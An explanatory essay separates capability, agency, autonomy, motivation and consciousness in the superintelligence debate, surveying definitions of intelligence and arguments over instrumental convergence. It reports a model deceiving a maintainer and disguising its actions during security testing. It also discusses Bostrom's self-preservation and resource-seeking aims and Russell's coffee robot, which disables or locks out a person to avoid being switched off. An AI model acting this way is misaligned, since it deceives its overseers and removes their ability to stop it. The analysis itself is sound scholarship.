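# How intelligence is confused with agency in the debate about superintelligence

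## Intelligence, agency and motivation as separate ideas

In the research literature, superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether anyone could build such a system safely, and some of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". People apply it to a system that solves hard problems, to one that works for days without help, and to one that seems to have purposes of its own. These are different properties, and someone who treats them as one can go from evidence that a machine is good at mathematics to a prediction about what it will try to do, without arguing for the step between.

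### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The modern idea of superintelligence comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway process that would follow.

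This definition covers only capability. It doesn't specify what the machine would pursue or whether it would act without instructions. Good addressed this separately, writing that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thus treated docility as a separate property that a machine might have or lack. He listed the further question of whether a machine could feel pain among the ethical problems.

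Good had for some years treated a machine's aims as separate from its intelligence. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that it would be important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) addresses the objection that machines cannot have proper motivation because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. Good replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. Good also allowed that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. Good treated selfishness as a possible trait of an intelligent machine, but did not argue that intelligence would produce it.

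### The terms

Capability is what a system can do when given a task, regardless of what it tends to do otherwise. "Intelligence" commonly means capability, but experts also use the word for speed of learning or success in reaching goals, and their formal definitions differ in the same way.

Agency is choosing and carrying out actions that steer towards an outcome as circumstances change. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give the example of a chess program that reliably works towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. An observer can establish this from the games without assuming that the program wants to win. The measurable part of agency is goal-directedness, the extent to which a system uses its capability to pursue a goal. A system may leave some of its capability unused. For example, a model may have every skill that a long task requires and still stop halfway through.

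Autonomy is how long and how widely a system operates without human direction, whoever set its goal. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is. They imagine an agent asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and request stay fixed, so the model's capability does not change, but the user's role varies across five levels. At the first level, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a page on request. At the third, the agent draws up the plan and does the reading while the user comments, redirects or pauses the work. At the fifth, the user only observes.

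Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they tie to the range of actions a system can take. On their account, an agent that can call only a calculator has little agency, but it may run in the background all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

Motivation is what a system is disposed to pursue, including goals that nobody gave it. It can vary while capability stays fixed. For example, a programmer could reverse a strong chess program's objective so that it searched just as deeply for ways to lose. Researchers cannot observe motivation directly and mostly work from propensity, which is how often a system behaves in a certain way rather than whether it can.

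Consciousness is a different kind of property from intelligence, agency and motivation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's test for phenomenal consciousness, which is whether it feels like anything to be the system. The survey distinguishes this from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and controlling action, and from sentience, which is experience that feels good or bad. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that intelligence is mainly about doing, while consciousness is mostly about being. A test of what a system does can therefore establish its capability without settling whether it has experiences.

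### Three systems compared

Here are rough ratings for a chess engine, a language model that answers a single mathematics question, and a mediocre shopping agent that a customer leaves running for a week.

| System | Capability | Autonomy | Source of its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Far above any human at chess, nil elsewhere | Low: it picks its own moves, inside a game that people start and end | The programmers, who made winning its objective |
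| Language model answering one mathematics question | High, and over many subjects | Almost none: one question, one answer | The person who typed the question |
| Shopping agent running for a week | Mediocre: it misses discounts and orders the wrong size | High: it searches, compares and pays with nobody checking | The customer, within limits that the vendor chose |

Ranking the three systems by capability gives close to the reverse of ranking them by autonomy. The chess engine pursues its goal most single-mindedly and has agency in Grey and Segerie's behavioural sense, but only on the chessboard. The language model could probably outperform the shopping agent at shopping, but it does nothing after it prints its answer. The shopping agent is the least capable of the three and the most likely to cost somebody money soon.

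The ratings can also change. If a developer connected the language model to a browser and a payment card and left it running, it would have as much autonomy as the shopping agent without any retraining. An assessment of the model can therefore be misleading if the product around it has since changed.

The goal did not come from the machine in any of the three examples. The shopping agent is less clear-cut, because it may open an account with a new shop without being asked if it cannot buy the shoes otherwise. Such aims are called instrumental goals. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) defines them as goals that nobody programmed into a system but that help it reach its programmed goals. Fourie gives a much more serious example. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model, created several fake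 identities during cyber-security testing, tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie calls this anecdotal evidence, which seems right. The overall goal still came from people. The incident shows that a system can supply objectionable steps towards somebody else's goal, but it is much weaker evidence that the system had an ultimate aim of its own.

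### How recent typologies divide up agency

Several researchers have tried to replace the yes-or-no question "is it an agent?" with a set of ratings. The most detailed attempt, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), scores systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings, and how consequential those surroundings are), goal complexity and generality. It rates four older systems. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets a 3 for autonomy and a 1 for efficacy, because its actions affect only the board. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 4 on both. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 on both but scores higher than the car on generality, 3 to 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools matches AlphaGo's 3 for autonomy and scores higher on the other three scales.

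Two authors assigned those scores to four systems using their own judgment, so the scores illustrate that the properties can vary separately but cannot establish how often they do. The scheme also has no separate scale for motivation, the property that worries people most. Goal complexity measures how intricate a goal a system can handle, which is a form of capability. The origin of the goal matters only at the top level, which is reserved for systems that generate their own goals.

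Other typologies divide agency differently. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats "agenticness" as a spectrum with four conditions: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. Fourie classifies a system's agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A corporation, for instance, is a collective, non-human, legal agent, and it can be sued whether or not anyone thinks it has a conscience. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a set of experiments on how people assign blame, uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only component of agency the experiments vary. That is a reasonable choice for an experiment, but applying the results to agency in general would overstate them.

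Writers disagree about what agency is, as well as what to call it. Fourie describes a standard view on which agency requires internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause intentional action, and a functionalist view on which agency comes in degrees and begins with mere interaction between a system and its environment. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns software engineers that the industry uses "agentic" as a technical term, without any such philosophical commitment. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that an AI system is a complex tool with no meaningful agency, because people outside the system set its "intentions". Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, require an agent to draw its own boundary and to have norms that follow from its own conditions of existence. On that basis, Barandiaran and Almendros, whom Fourie cites, conclude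 that current language models are not agents.

Whether the chess engine counts as an agent depends on whether the source of its goal matters. If it does, the engine is a tool however well it plays. If steady pursuit of an outcome is enough, the engine is a narrow agent. The behavioural sense is more useful for predicting what a system will do, since a missile can reach its target even though someone else chose it. But the source of the goal matters a great deal when deciding who is responsible, and *AI Narrative Breakdown* reasonably objects that talk of independent agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that deploy AI systems.

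### Four mistakes

If the properties can vary separately, then four common inferences fail, at least as they stand.

1. Inferring motives from capability. The usual form is "a smarter machine will want power". Capability concerns what a system could do, so the conclusion needs another premise, for example that training for capability also instils ambition, or that power is useful for almost any goal. The second of these is the claim known as instrumental convergence. Either might be true, but each needs its own argument.

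2. Inferring safety from the absence of such motives. People who reject the idea of a power-hungry machine sometimes conclude that there is nothing to fear. Good's homing missile has no ambitions and feels nothing. A person can supply the harmful goal, or a system can carry out a harmless one badly, and how much damage follows depends on what the system can reach.

3. Treating autonomous operation as a sign of intelligence. The calculator agent that runs all day is the plainest counterexample, and the shopping agent is the one that customers are likelier to meet. The reverse inference fails too: a system that waits for each prompt may be far more capable than one that never stops.

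4. Treating either capability or autonomy as consciousness. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared that LaMDA, a chatbot, was conscious and had feelings. Seth knows of nobody who has said so of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, although its inner workings are rather similar. What differs is that LaMDA produced language. Seth blames three biases: taking the human case as the definition, placing humans above everything else, and projecting human qualities onto things that resemble people only on the surface.

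### What hangs on the distinction

Specialists already use this separation when they assess the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way of regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes whether systems have the capabilities to undermine control from how often and why they use them. A test of hacking skill, for example, measures only capability. The Consensus finds growing evidence of these capabilities but judges them still insufficient for an actual loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds too little evidence to tell whether today's capabilities and propensities would grow into such a risk.

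The remedies also differ. If a capable system is in the wrong hands, the remedy is security and control over access. If the system has a bad propensity, developers have to change its training. If it has too much autonomy, they can require a person to approve each step, and they can do that right away with the existing model. Someone who thinks of all this as "intelligence" sees only one thing to adjust, and will tend to conclude either that progress must stop or that there is no problem.

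Some theorists deny that linking intelligence with agency is a mistake. Grey and Segerie accept that tools and agents differ, but argue that tools evolve into agents. They say that hard real-world tasks require plans that change with circumstances, and that customers would rather pay for "increase customer satisfaction" than for "send this email". They therefore expect capability and agency to arrive together in commercial products, even though the two are separable in principle. Seth's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, also challenges the separation because it includes the pursuit of goals, though it leaves open whose goals they are. The fourth mistake has defenders too. Computational functionalists hold that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks that conscious machines already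 exist. Seth rejects both positions.

Grey and Segerie's argument is the most troublesome of these because it does not depend on anyone confusing intelligence with agency. It depends on firms building what buyers want, so it supports a forecast about the market better than a general law about minds. It gives no reason to expect that the resulting agents would want power for its own sake. Developers could keep a very capable system under close control, but that offers little protection if their customers keep paying them to give it more autonomy.

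## What expert definitions of intelligence include

Expert definitions of intelligence differ in how much agency they include. A definition in terms of goals describes an agent, so people who start from it will find it natural to ask what a superintelligence would pursue. If intelligence is instead defined in terms of tasks, it remains open whether a superintelligence would pursue anything.

### Success in reaching goals

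The best-known formal definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. They collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and condensed ten of them into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

Legg and Hutter's definition mentions goals partly because of how they chose the ten definitions it draws on. They picked definitions that shared a perspective, such as David Wechsler's, which includes the ability to "act purposefully". They separately discuss a statement signed by 52 experts, which lists reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly but does not mention goals. Legg and Hutter see no conflict, because those abilities allow people to achieve goals. But a system that had all the abilities and never used them would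 be intelligent by the experts' list and not by Legg and Hutter's definition.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having any objective, but they set this possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would make no practical difference. They quote a definition by the AI pioneer John McCarthy as close to their own, but McCarthy called intelligence only "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". By his definition, a system that works out what to do could be intelligent even if someone else carries it out.

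Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It is a rule too, and gives the probability of each next observation and reward. A reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is.
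- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.
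- Σ (sigma) means adding up the weighted rewards over every such environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The sum covers so many environments that doing one task brilliantly adds little to a system's score. By Legg and Hutter's reasoning, the chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Nobody can calculate a real system's exact score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the formula serves as a definition of intelligence rather than a test for it.

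### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Suppose also that a system that does nothing gets no reward in any of them.

| System | Reward in the first (weight 1/2) | Reward in the second (weight 1/4) | Reward in the third (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
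| Store of the same knowledge that never acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The store, plus a simple program that carries out its advice | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Saboteur that knows as much as the planner and avoids every reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner's score is (1/2 × 0.8) + (1/4 × 0.6) + (1/8 × 0.4) = 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.60. The store contains all of the planner's knowledge, including the best move in each situation, but it never makes a move. Adding a trivial program that looks up the best move and makes it brings the score back to 0.60 without adding any knowledge.

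Legg and Hutter would accept this result. When they consider whether a library is intelligent, they say that knowledge is not enough unless something can use it effectively. They criticise a rival test on similar grounds, arguing that success in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator".

An agent that deliberately performs badly is a harder case for them. They describe an agent that acts at random as the least intelligent, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". A score near zero can therefore mean that a system lacks ability, takes no action or has a different goal. The formula measures capability and the pursuit of reward together without separating them.

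A system needs little agency to get a low score on Legg and Hutter's formula. In one of their examples, the agent only guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, and each guess counts as an action. A language model that answers questions would qualify on the same basis. A high score requires agency in the full sense, because an agent that does well across many environments has to make plans and revise them as it learns. In another example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward now, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down.

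Motivation is different, because the environment supplies the reward. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal, which works for treats whatever the trick. The planner's 0.60 shows that it pursues reward when the environment offers it. It doesn't show what the planner would do, if anything, without a reward signal.

### Means, ends and steering

Other goal-based definitions are less formal. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who defines machines as intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives". Russell calls this the standard model. His definition describes an agent because it requires both actions and objectives, but the objectives can be anything and can come from anyone.

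The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses two ideas that are easy to confuse. The first is superintelligence in the usual research sense, which covers only capability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) credits this sense to Bostrom's 2014 book. The second is intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, which Bostrom uses when he discusses what a superintelligent system might do. In the standard example, a machine's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and its intelligence is how well it finds ways to make them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, relies on this second sense.

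Someone skilled at working out how to achieve goals needs a goal to work on, but it can be someone else's, and they can make a plan without carrying it out. A travel agent can find the cheapest route to Lisbon without wanting to go there.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, include action in their definition. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), defines intelligence by the work it does, which is predicting what will happen and steering towards an outcome. They chose examples unlike a human mind: the stock market, which does the work of predicting share prices, and the chess program Stockfish, which steers games towards checkmate.

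Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction and steering behave differently as a system improves. Predictions can be checked against what happens, so good predictors with the same information tend to agree. There is no similar check on where a system ought to steer, and two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. The destination is a "free parameter", meaning that skill does not determine it. Their definition therefore includes agency but does not specify a particular motivation.

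Reason magazine's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares's book of "a linguistic sleight of hand" that puts its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. This is about half right, because under the definition a superintelligence will certainly be good at steering something. But the definition does not specify a lethal destination or how much of the world the system can affect. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, steers only a chessboard. Yudkowsky and Soares need further arguments for both points, and they offer some. They also say that readers are free to define intelligence differently elsewhere.

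Their case for including steering at all is weaker than it looks. They appeal to a decision theory result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. As they summarise it, any entity that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, which describes how it trades off outcomes. This argument assumes that the entity already pursues outcomes, so it cannot show that a very good predictor must pursue them.

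They argue separately that superhuman prediction takes planning. For example, an AI trying to discover a law of physics may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change course. They also count choosing which thought to think next as a kind of steering. The magnet example supports their argument well, because getting magnets means acting on the world. The point about thoughts is weaker support, since a system could direct its own calculations very well and still have no tendency to affect anything outside them.

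### Speed of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by success at tasks, arguing that developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays excellent chess must have learned it, so the skill is evidence of a general ability to learn, but a chess program may have learned nothing because its programmers worked out how it should play. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

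Chollet's formal model separates the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces, which performs the task by responding to each situation. In one example, the intelligent system is an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games, and the skill program is the finished network for one game. During evaluation, the skill program works alone. Chollet calls this a conceptual device and notes that in real life the whole system keeps adapting. Still, under this model, a program could pursue victory in a game relentlessly without having any intelligence of its own, because it is only the product of an intelligent system.

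In Chollet's definition, the task supplies the score, as the environment does in Legg and Hutter's. Chollet assumes that the intelligent system has the goal of producing good skill programs, and writes that he does "not attempt to model why" it should pursue this goal. Because he assumes the system's motivation, a high score is not evidence about it.

Chollet also proposed a test made up of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It relies only on knowledge that people probably have from birth, so that having read more gives no advantage. That knowledge includes the expectation that some objects are agents with intentions. For example, people who see one moving object follow another may infer that the first is chasing and the second is fleeing. A system may need to recognise agency to solve the puzzles, but it does not need to have agency itself.

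### What a system can do

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people across most cognitive work. Early descriptions included autonomy. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) recounts that Legg suggested the term in 2001 as a book title, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. The book described AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". OpenAI's 2018 charter still defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

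Legg has since co-written two DeepMind frameworks that take autonomy out of the definition. The earlier one, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), rates systems on performance and generality. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a superintelligence outperforms every human over a wide range of tasks. A system does not have to be conscious or deployed to count as an AGI.

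Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on its own scale, which runs from tasks done without AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. They write that capability "unlocks" the higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people choose. In their comparison, the owner of a car that can drive itself anywhere may still drive it for pleasure, to teach a learner or because the sensors have failed.

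The separation between capability and autonomy is not complete. Morris and colleagues expected that full autonomy would probably require AGI at the 99th percentile or above. Feng and colleagues disagree, arguing that a fairly weak agent can work autonomously if its task is simple and well defined. Morris and colleagues also assume that a fully autonomous AI behaves acceptably without continuous oversight and knows when to consult a person, yet they list misalignment among the risks at that level. A badly behaved agent that a customer leaves running for a week has plenty of autonomy in the ordinary sense, but it would not meet their description of full autonomy.

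*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) raises a different objection, that these levels describe how people decide to deploy a system, not the system's own capacity to direct itself. That is correct, so a high autonomy rating is not evidence of motivation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Researchers who define autonomy and capability separately can therefore end up measuring the same thing twice.

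Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. They define an AGI as an AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They score ten components worth 10% each, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

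An agent would need some of the skills they test. The reasoning component has five skills, including planning, which they define as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal. The memory component includes applying a user's preferences "consistently and unprompted over time". But a system could have all these skills and do nothing between requests.

Hendrycks and colleagues define the more alarming properties separately from AGI. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Recursive AI" can carry out AI research from start to finish without human input. Either could arrive before or after AGI. Both definitions still describe capabilities, so a Self-Sustaining AI must be able to defend its existence but need not be inclined to do so.

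Burnell and colleagues come closer to including agency, because their ten mental faculties include "executive functions", the abilities that support goal-directed behaviour, such as planning and holding back an impulse. They leave out propensities, such as how willing a system is to take risks and how well its behaviour fits human values, which they think other tests should measure.

They also recommend testing a whole system with its built-in tools. They admit this is awkward, because a model's intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This happens in the worked example, where a simple program raises a score from 0 to 0.60.

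### The definitions compared

| Definition | What it measures | Does it include agency? | Does it include motivation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Ability to achieve goals in many environments | Yes | Only the pursuit of a reward that the environment supplies |
| Russell | How far actions can be expected to achieve objectives | Yes | It needs objectives, but any will do |
| Bostrom on superintelligence | Cognitive performance far above the human level | No | No |
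| Bostrom on intelligence | Skill at finding means to ends | Not necessarily: others can carry out the plan | No: any end will do |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Predicting and steering | Yes, through steering | It needs a destination, but any will do |
| Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Partly: the system must learn, but a separate program does the task | It assumes a goal and does not explain it |
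| Morris and colleagues | Performance and generality | No: autonomy has its own scale | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match with a well-educated adult's abilities | No, though planning is one of the abilities | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten mental faculties, against a human sample | No, though some faculties support it | No: propensities need other tests |

Several of these definitions include agency, but none includes a wish for power or survival, or any other particular final goal. The definitions therefore don't support inferring motives from capability.

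### The assumptions behind definitions of AGI

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues looked for the value judgments in definitions of AGI and human-level AI. They start from the idea that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that describes and evaluates at once, as "health" does. Anyone who defines it has to decide which behaviour is worth having. They sort these decisions under nine headings:

- whether economic value is the measure
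- whether physical tasks count
- whether a machine must work in a human-like way
- how general it must be
- whether intelligence belongs to individuals or also to groups
- whether it is only a means to given ends
- whether a definition has to be measurable
- which tasks and benchmarks matter
- whether the psychologists' general factor of intelligence, known as *g*, applies to machines

They found such choices even in definitions presented as a neutral common language. Morris and colleagues, for instance, leave out physical tasks, although a test such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is no harder to specify than many mental ones. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which builds on the taxonomy, also cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who rejected the concept outright, writing in 1976 that intelligence is "a meaningless concept in and of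 itself".

The idea that matters most for superintelligence is what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the instrumentality thesis, which holds that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. They find it in the work of Legg and Hutter, Russell, and Bostrom. They argue that it is optional because a definition could also include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. Under such a definition, a machine that turned the world into paperclips would show a lack of intelligence, however good its engineering. A machine that could judge goals might refuse its instructions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that prospect attractive because people could work out goals together with such a machine, but someone who worries about losing control of AI could reasonably fear it.

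Their taxonomy is based on a reading of prominent definitions, so it does not show how common each assumption is. They also treat the instrumentality thesis as another name for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which confuses a decision about how to use a word with a claim about what kinds of mind could exist. For example, redefining "intelligence" to include good judgment about goals would not make the paperclip machine harder to build.

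The nine headings do not include autonomy. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous systems", but discuss only the economic half of that definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, does consider autonomy, and gives only partial credit to the approach Hendrycks and colleagues take, which is based on human intelligence tests. The structure of the tests implies that autonomous agency is not required, but the definition does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. Two people could therefore accept the same AGI score and still disagree about whether a system that only answers questions is an AGI.

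## Whether greater intelligence brings motives with it

The best-known critics and defenders of the argument that AI could destroy humanity agree that a machine would not want power merely because it was more intelligent. The critics take this as a reason not to worry, but the defenders based their argument on it.

### The charge of confusion

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the critics' case since at least 2015, when he remarked that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted in Shermer 2017, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*). He explained his reasoning in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), part of which became the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*.

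Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and holds that the goal comes from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Humans have both the ability to reason and an urge to dominate rivals because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Pinker argues that engineers don't have to combine the two, and could just as easily build something like the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He also compares AI to jet planes, which fly better than eagles but aren't expected to seize cattle.

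The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the same case in 2019 in *Scientific American*, in an article titled "Don't Fear the Terminator". They wrote that intelligence does not generate a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". They pointed to orangutans, which are very intelligent and live mostly alone, and to female Asian elephants, which cooperate without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species do fight over mates, so LeCun and Zador think dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. According to CoinGeek, LeCun also argued that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

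A few selected species and one physicist are a small sample, but they are enough to refute the claim that intelligence always brings a wish to dominate. Pinker describes one version of this claim, in which people argue that a superintelligent AI would domesticate or exterminate humans because humans did the same to less intelligent animals.

### Bostrom's two theses

Nick Bostrom had warned against this mistake several years earlier, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazines that showed alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would find human women attractive. Bostrom argues that an AI's motives could be even less human than the alien's, because the alien at least evolved.

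Bostrom then states the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence, in the means-ends sense, could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

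The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. It does not make a harmful goal likely, and Bostrom does not claim that engineers could easily give an AI any goal they liked. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the bare possibility and then rely on a stronger claim, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than they have shown. This is a fair criticism of anyone whose case for hostile AI rests on orthogonality alone.

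Bostrom gets the danger from a second thesis, instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims would help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents would probably adopt them. Bostrom discusses five:

- **Staying in existence.** An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal.
- **Keeping the same final goals.** If an agent's goals change, its future self will stop working towards the present ones.
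- **Thinking better.** Better reasoning usually leads to better decisions, although an agent with a reliable expert adviser may not need it.
- **Better technology.** It lets an agent get more of what it values from the same materials.
- **More resources.** Matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything.

Stephen Omohundro wrote about these aims before Bostrom and called them "drives". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to fill out their tax returns, but most do it because failing to would interfere with their other plans. A machine could have the same kind of reason to keep itself running, without any of the evolved psychology that Pinker and LeCun describe.

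How far an agent would try to expand depends on its situation. Bostrom expects unlimited expansion mainly from a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can acquire resources easily. An agent without the necessary technology, or one among equally powerful competitors, might not find expansion worthwhile.

### The robot that fetches coffee

In a Facebook discussion of LeCun and Zador's article, Stuart Russell reduced the argument to a very small example. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. Russell used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions that lead to various situations with known probabilities, and some situations bring a reward. The robot in his example is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off before it reaches the coffee, and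 the robot has a button that switches off the person.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person switches the robot off with probability *p*. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button first, its expected reward is 1. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan whenever *p* is above zero, even though Russell gave the robot no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

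LeCun accepted that Russell's argument was coherent but thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world" where brilliant engineers gave their machines foolish objectives. He gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself.
2. Nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Designers could add terms to the objective when problems appeared, as education and laws do for people.
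4. Even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine built solely to neutralise the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The first reply works for a robot that stops when it has delivered the coffee. But Bostrom had already described a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips and, after making them, keeps acquiring resources to check its count, because each check makes success slightly more certain without sacrificing anything the machine values. The fifth reply relies on a generalisation that LeCun did not defend. Russell found the idea of defensive robots "frankly terrifying".

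Zador questioned whether pressing the button would be the best plan. He argued that killing people is risky because others might retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough not to fear them would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural choice. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody could switch off was also something to avoid.

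Extending Russell's sum shows how much depends on the details. Here *p* is 1%, and the penalties and other probabilities are invented.

| Version of the problem | Expected reward if the robot leaves everyone alone | Expected reward if it interferes | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's original | 0.99 | 1.00 | Switch off the person |
| The designers subtract 0.50 for switching off a person | 0.99 | 0.50 | Leave the person alone |
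| No penalty, but a 5% chance that others retaliate and stop the robot | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leave the person alone |
| The 0.50 penalty applies, but the robot can lock the person out at no cost | 0.99 | 1.00 | Lock the door |

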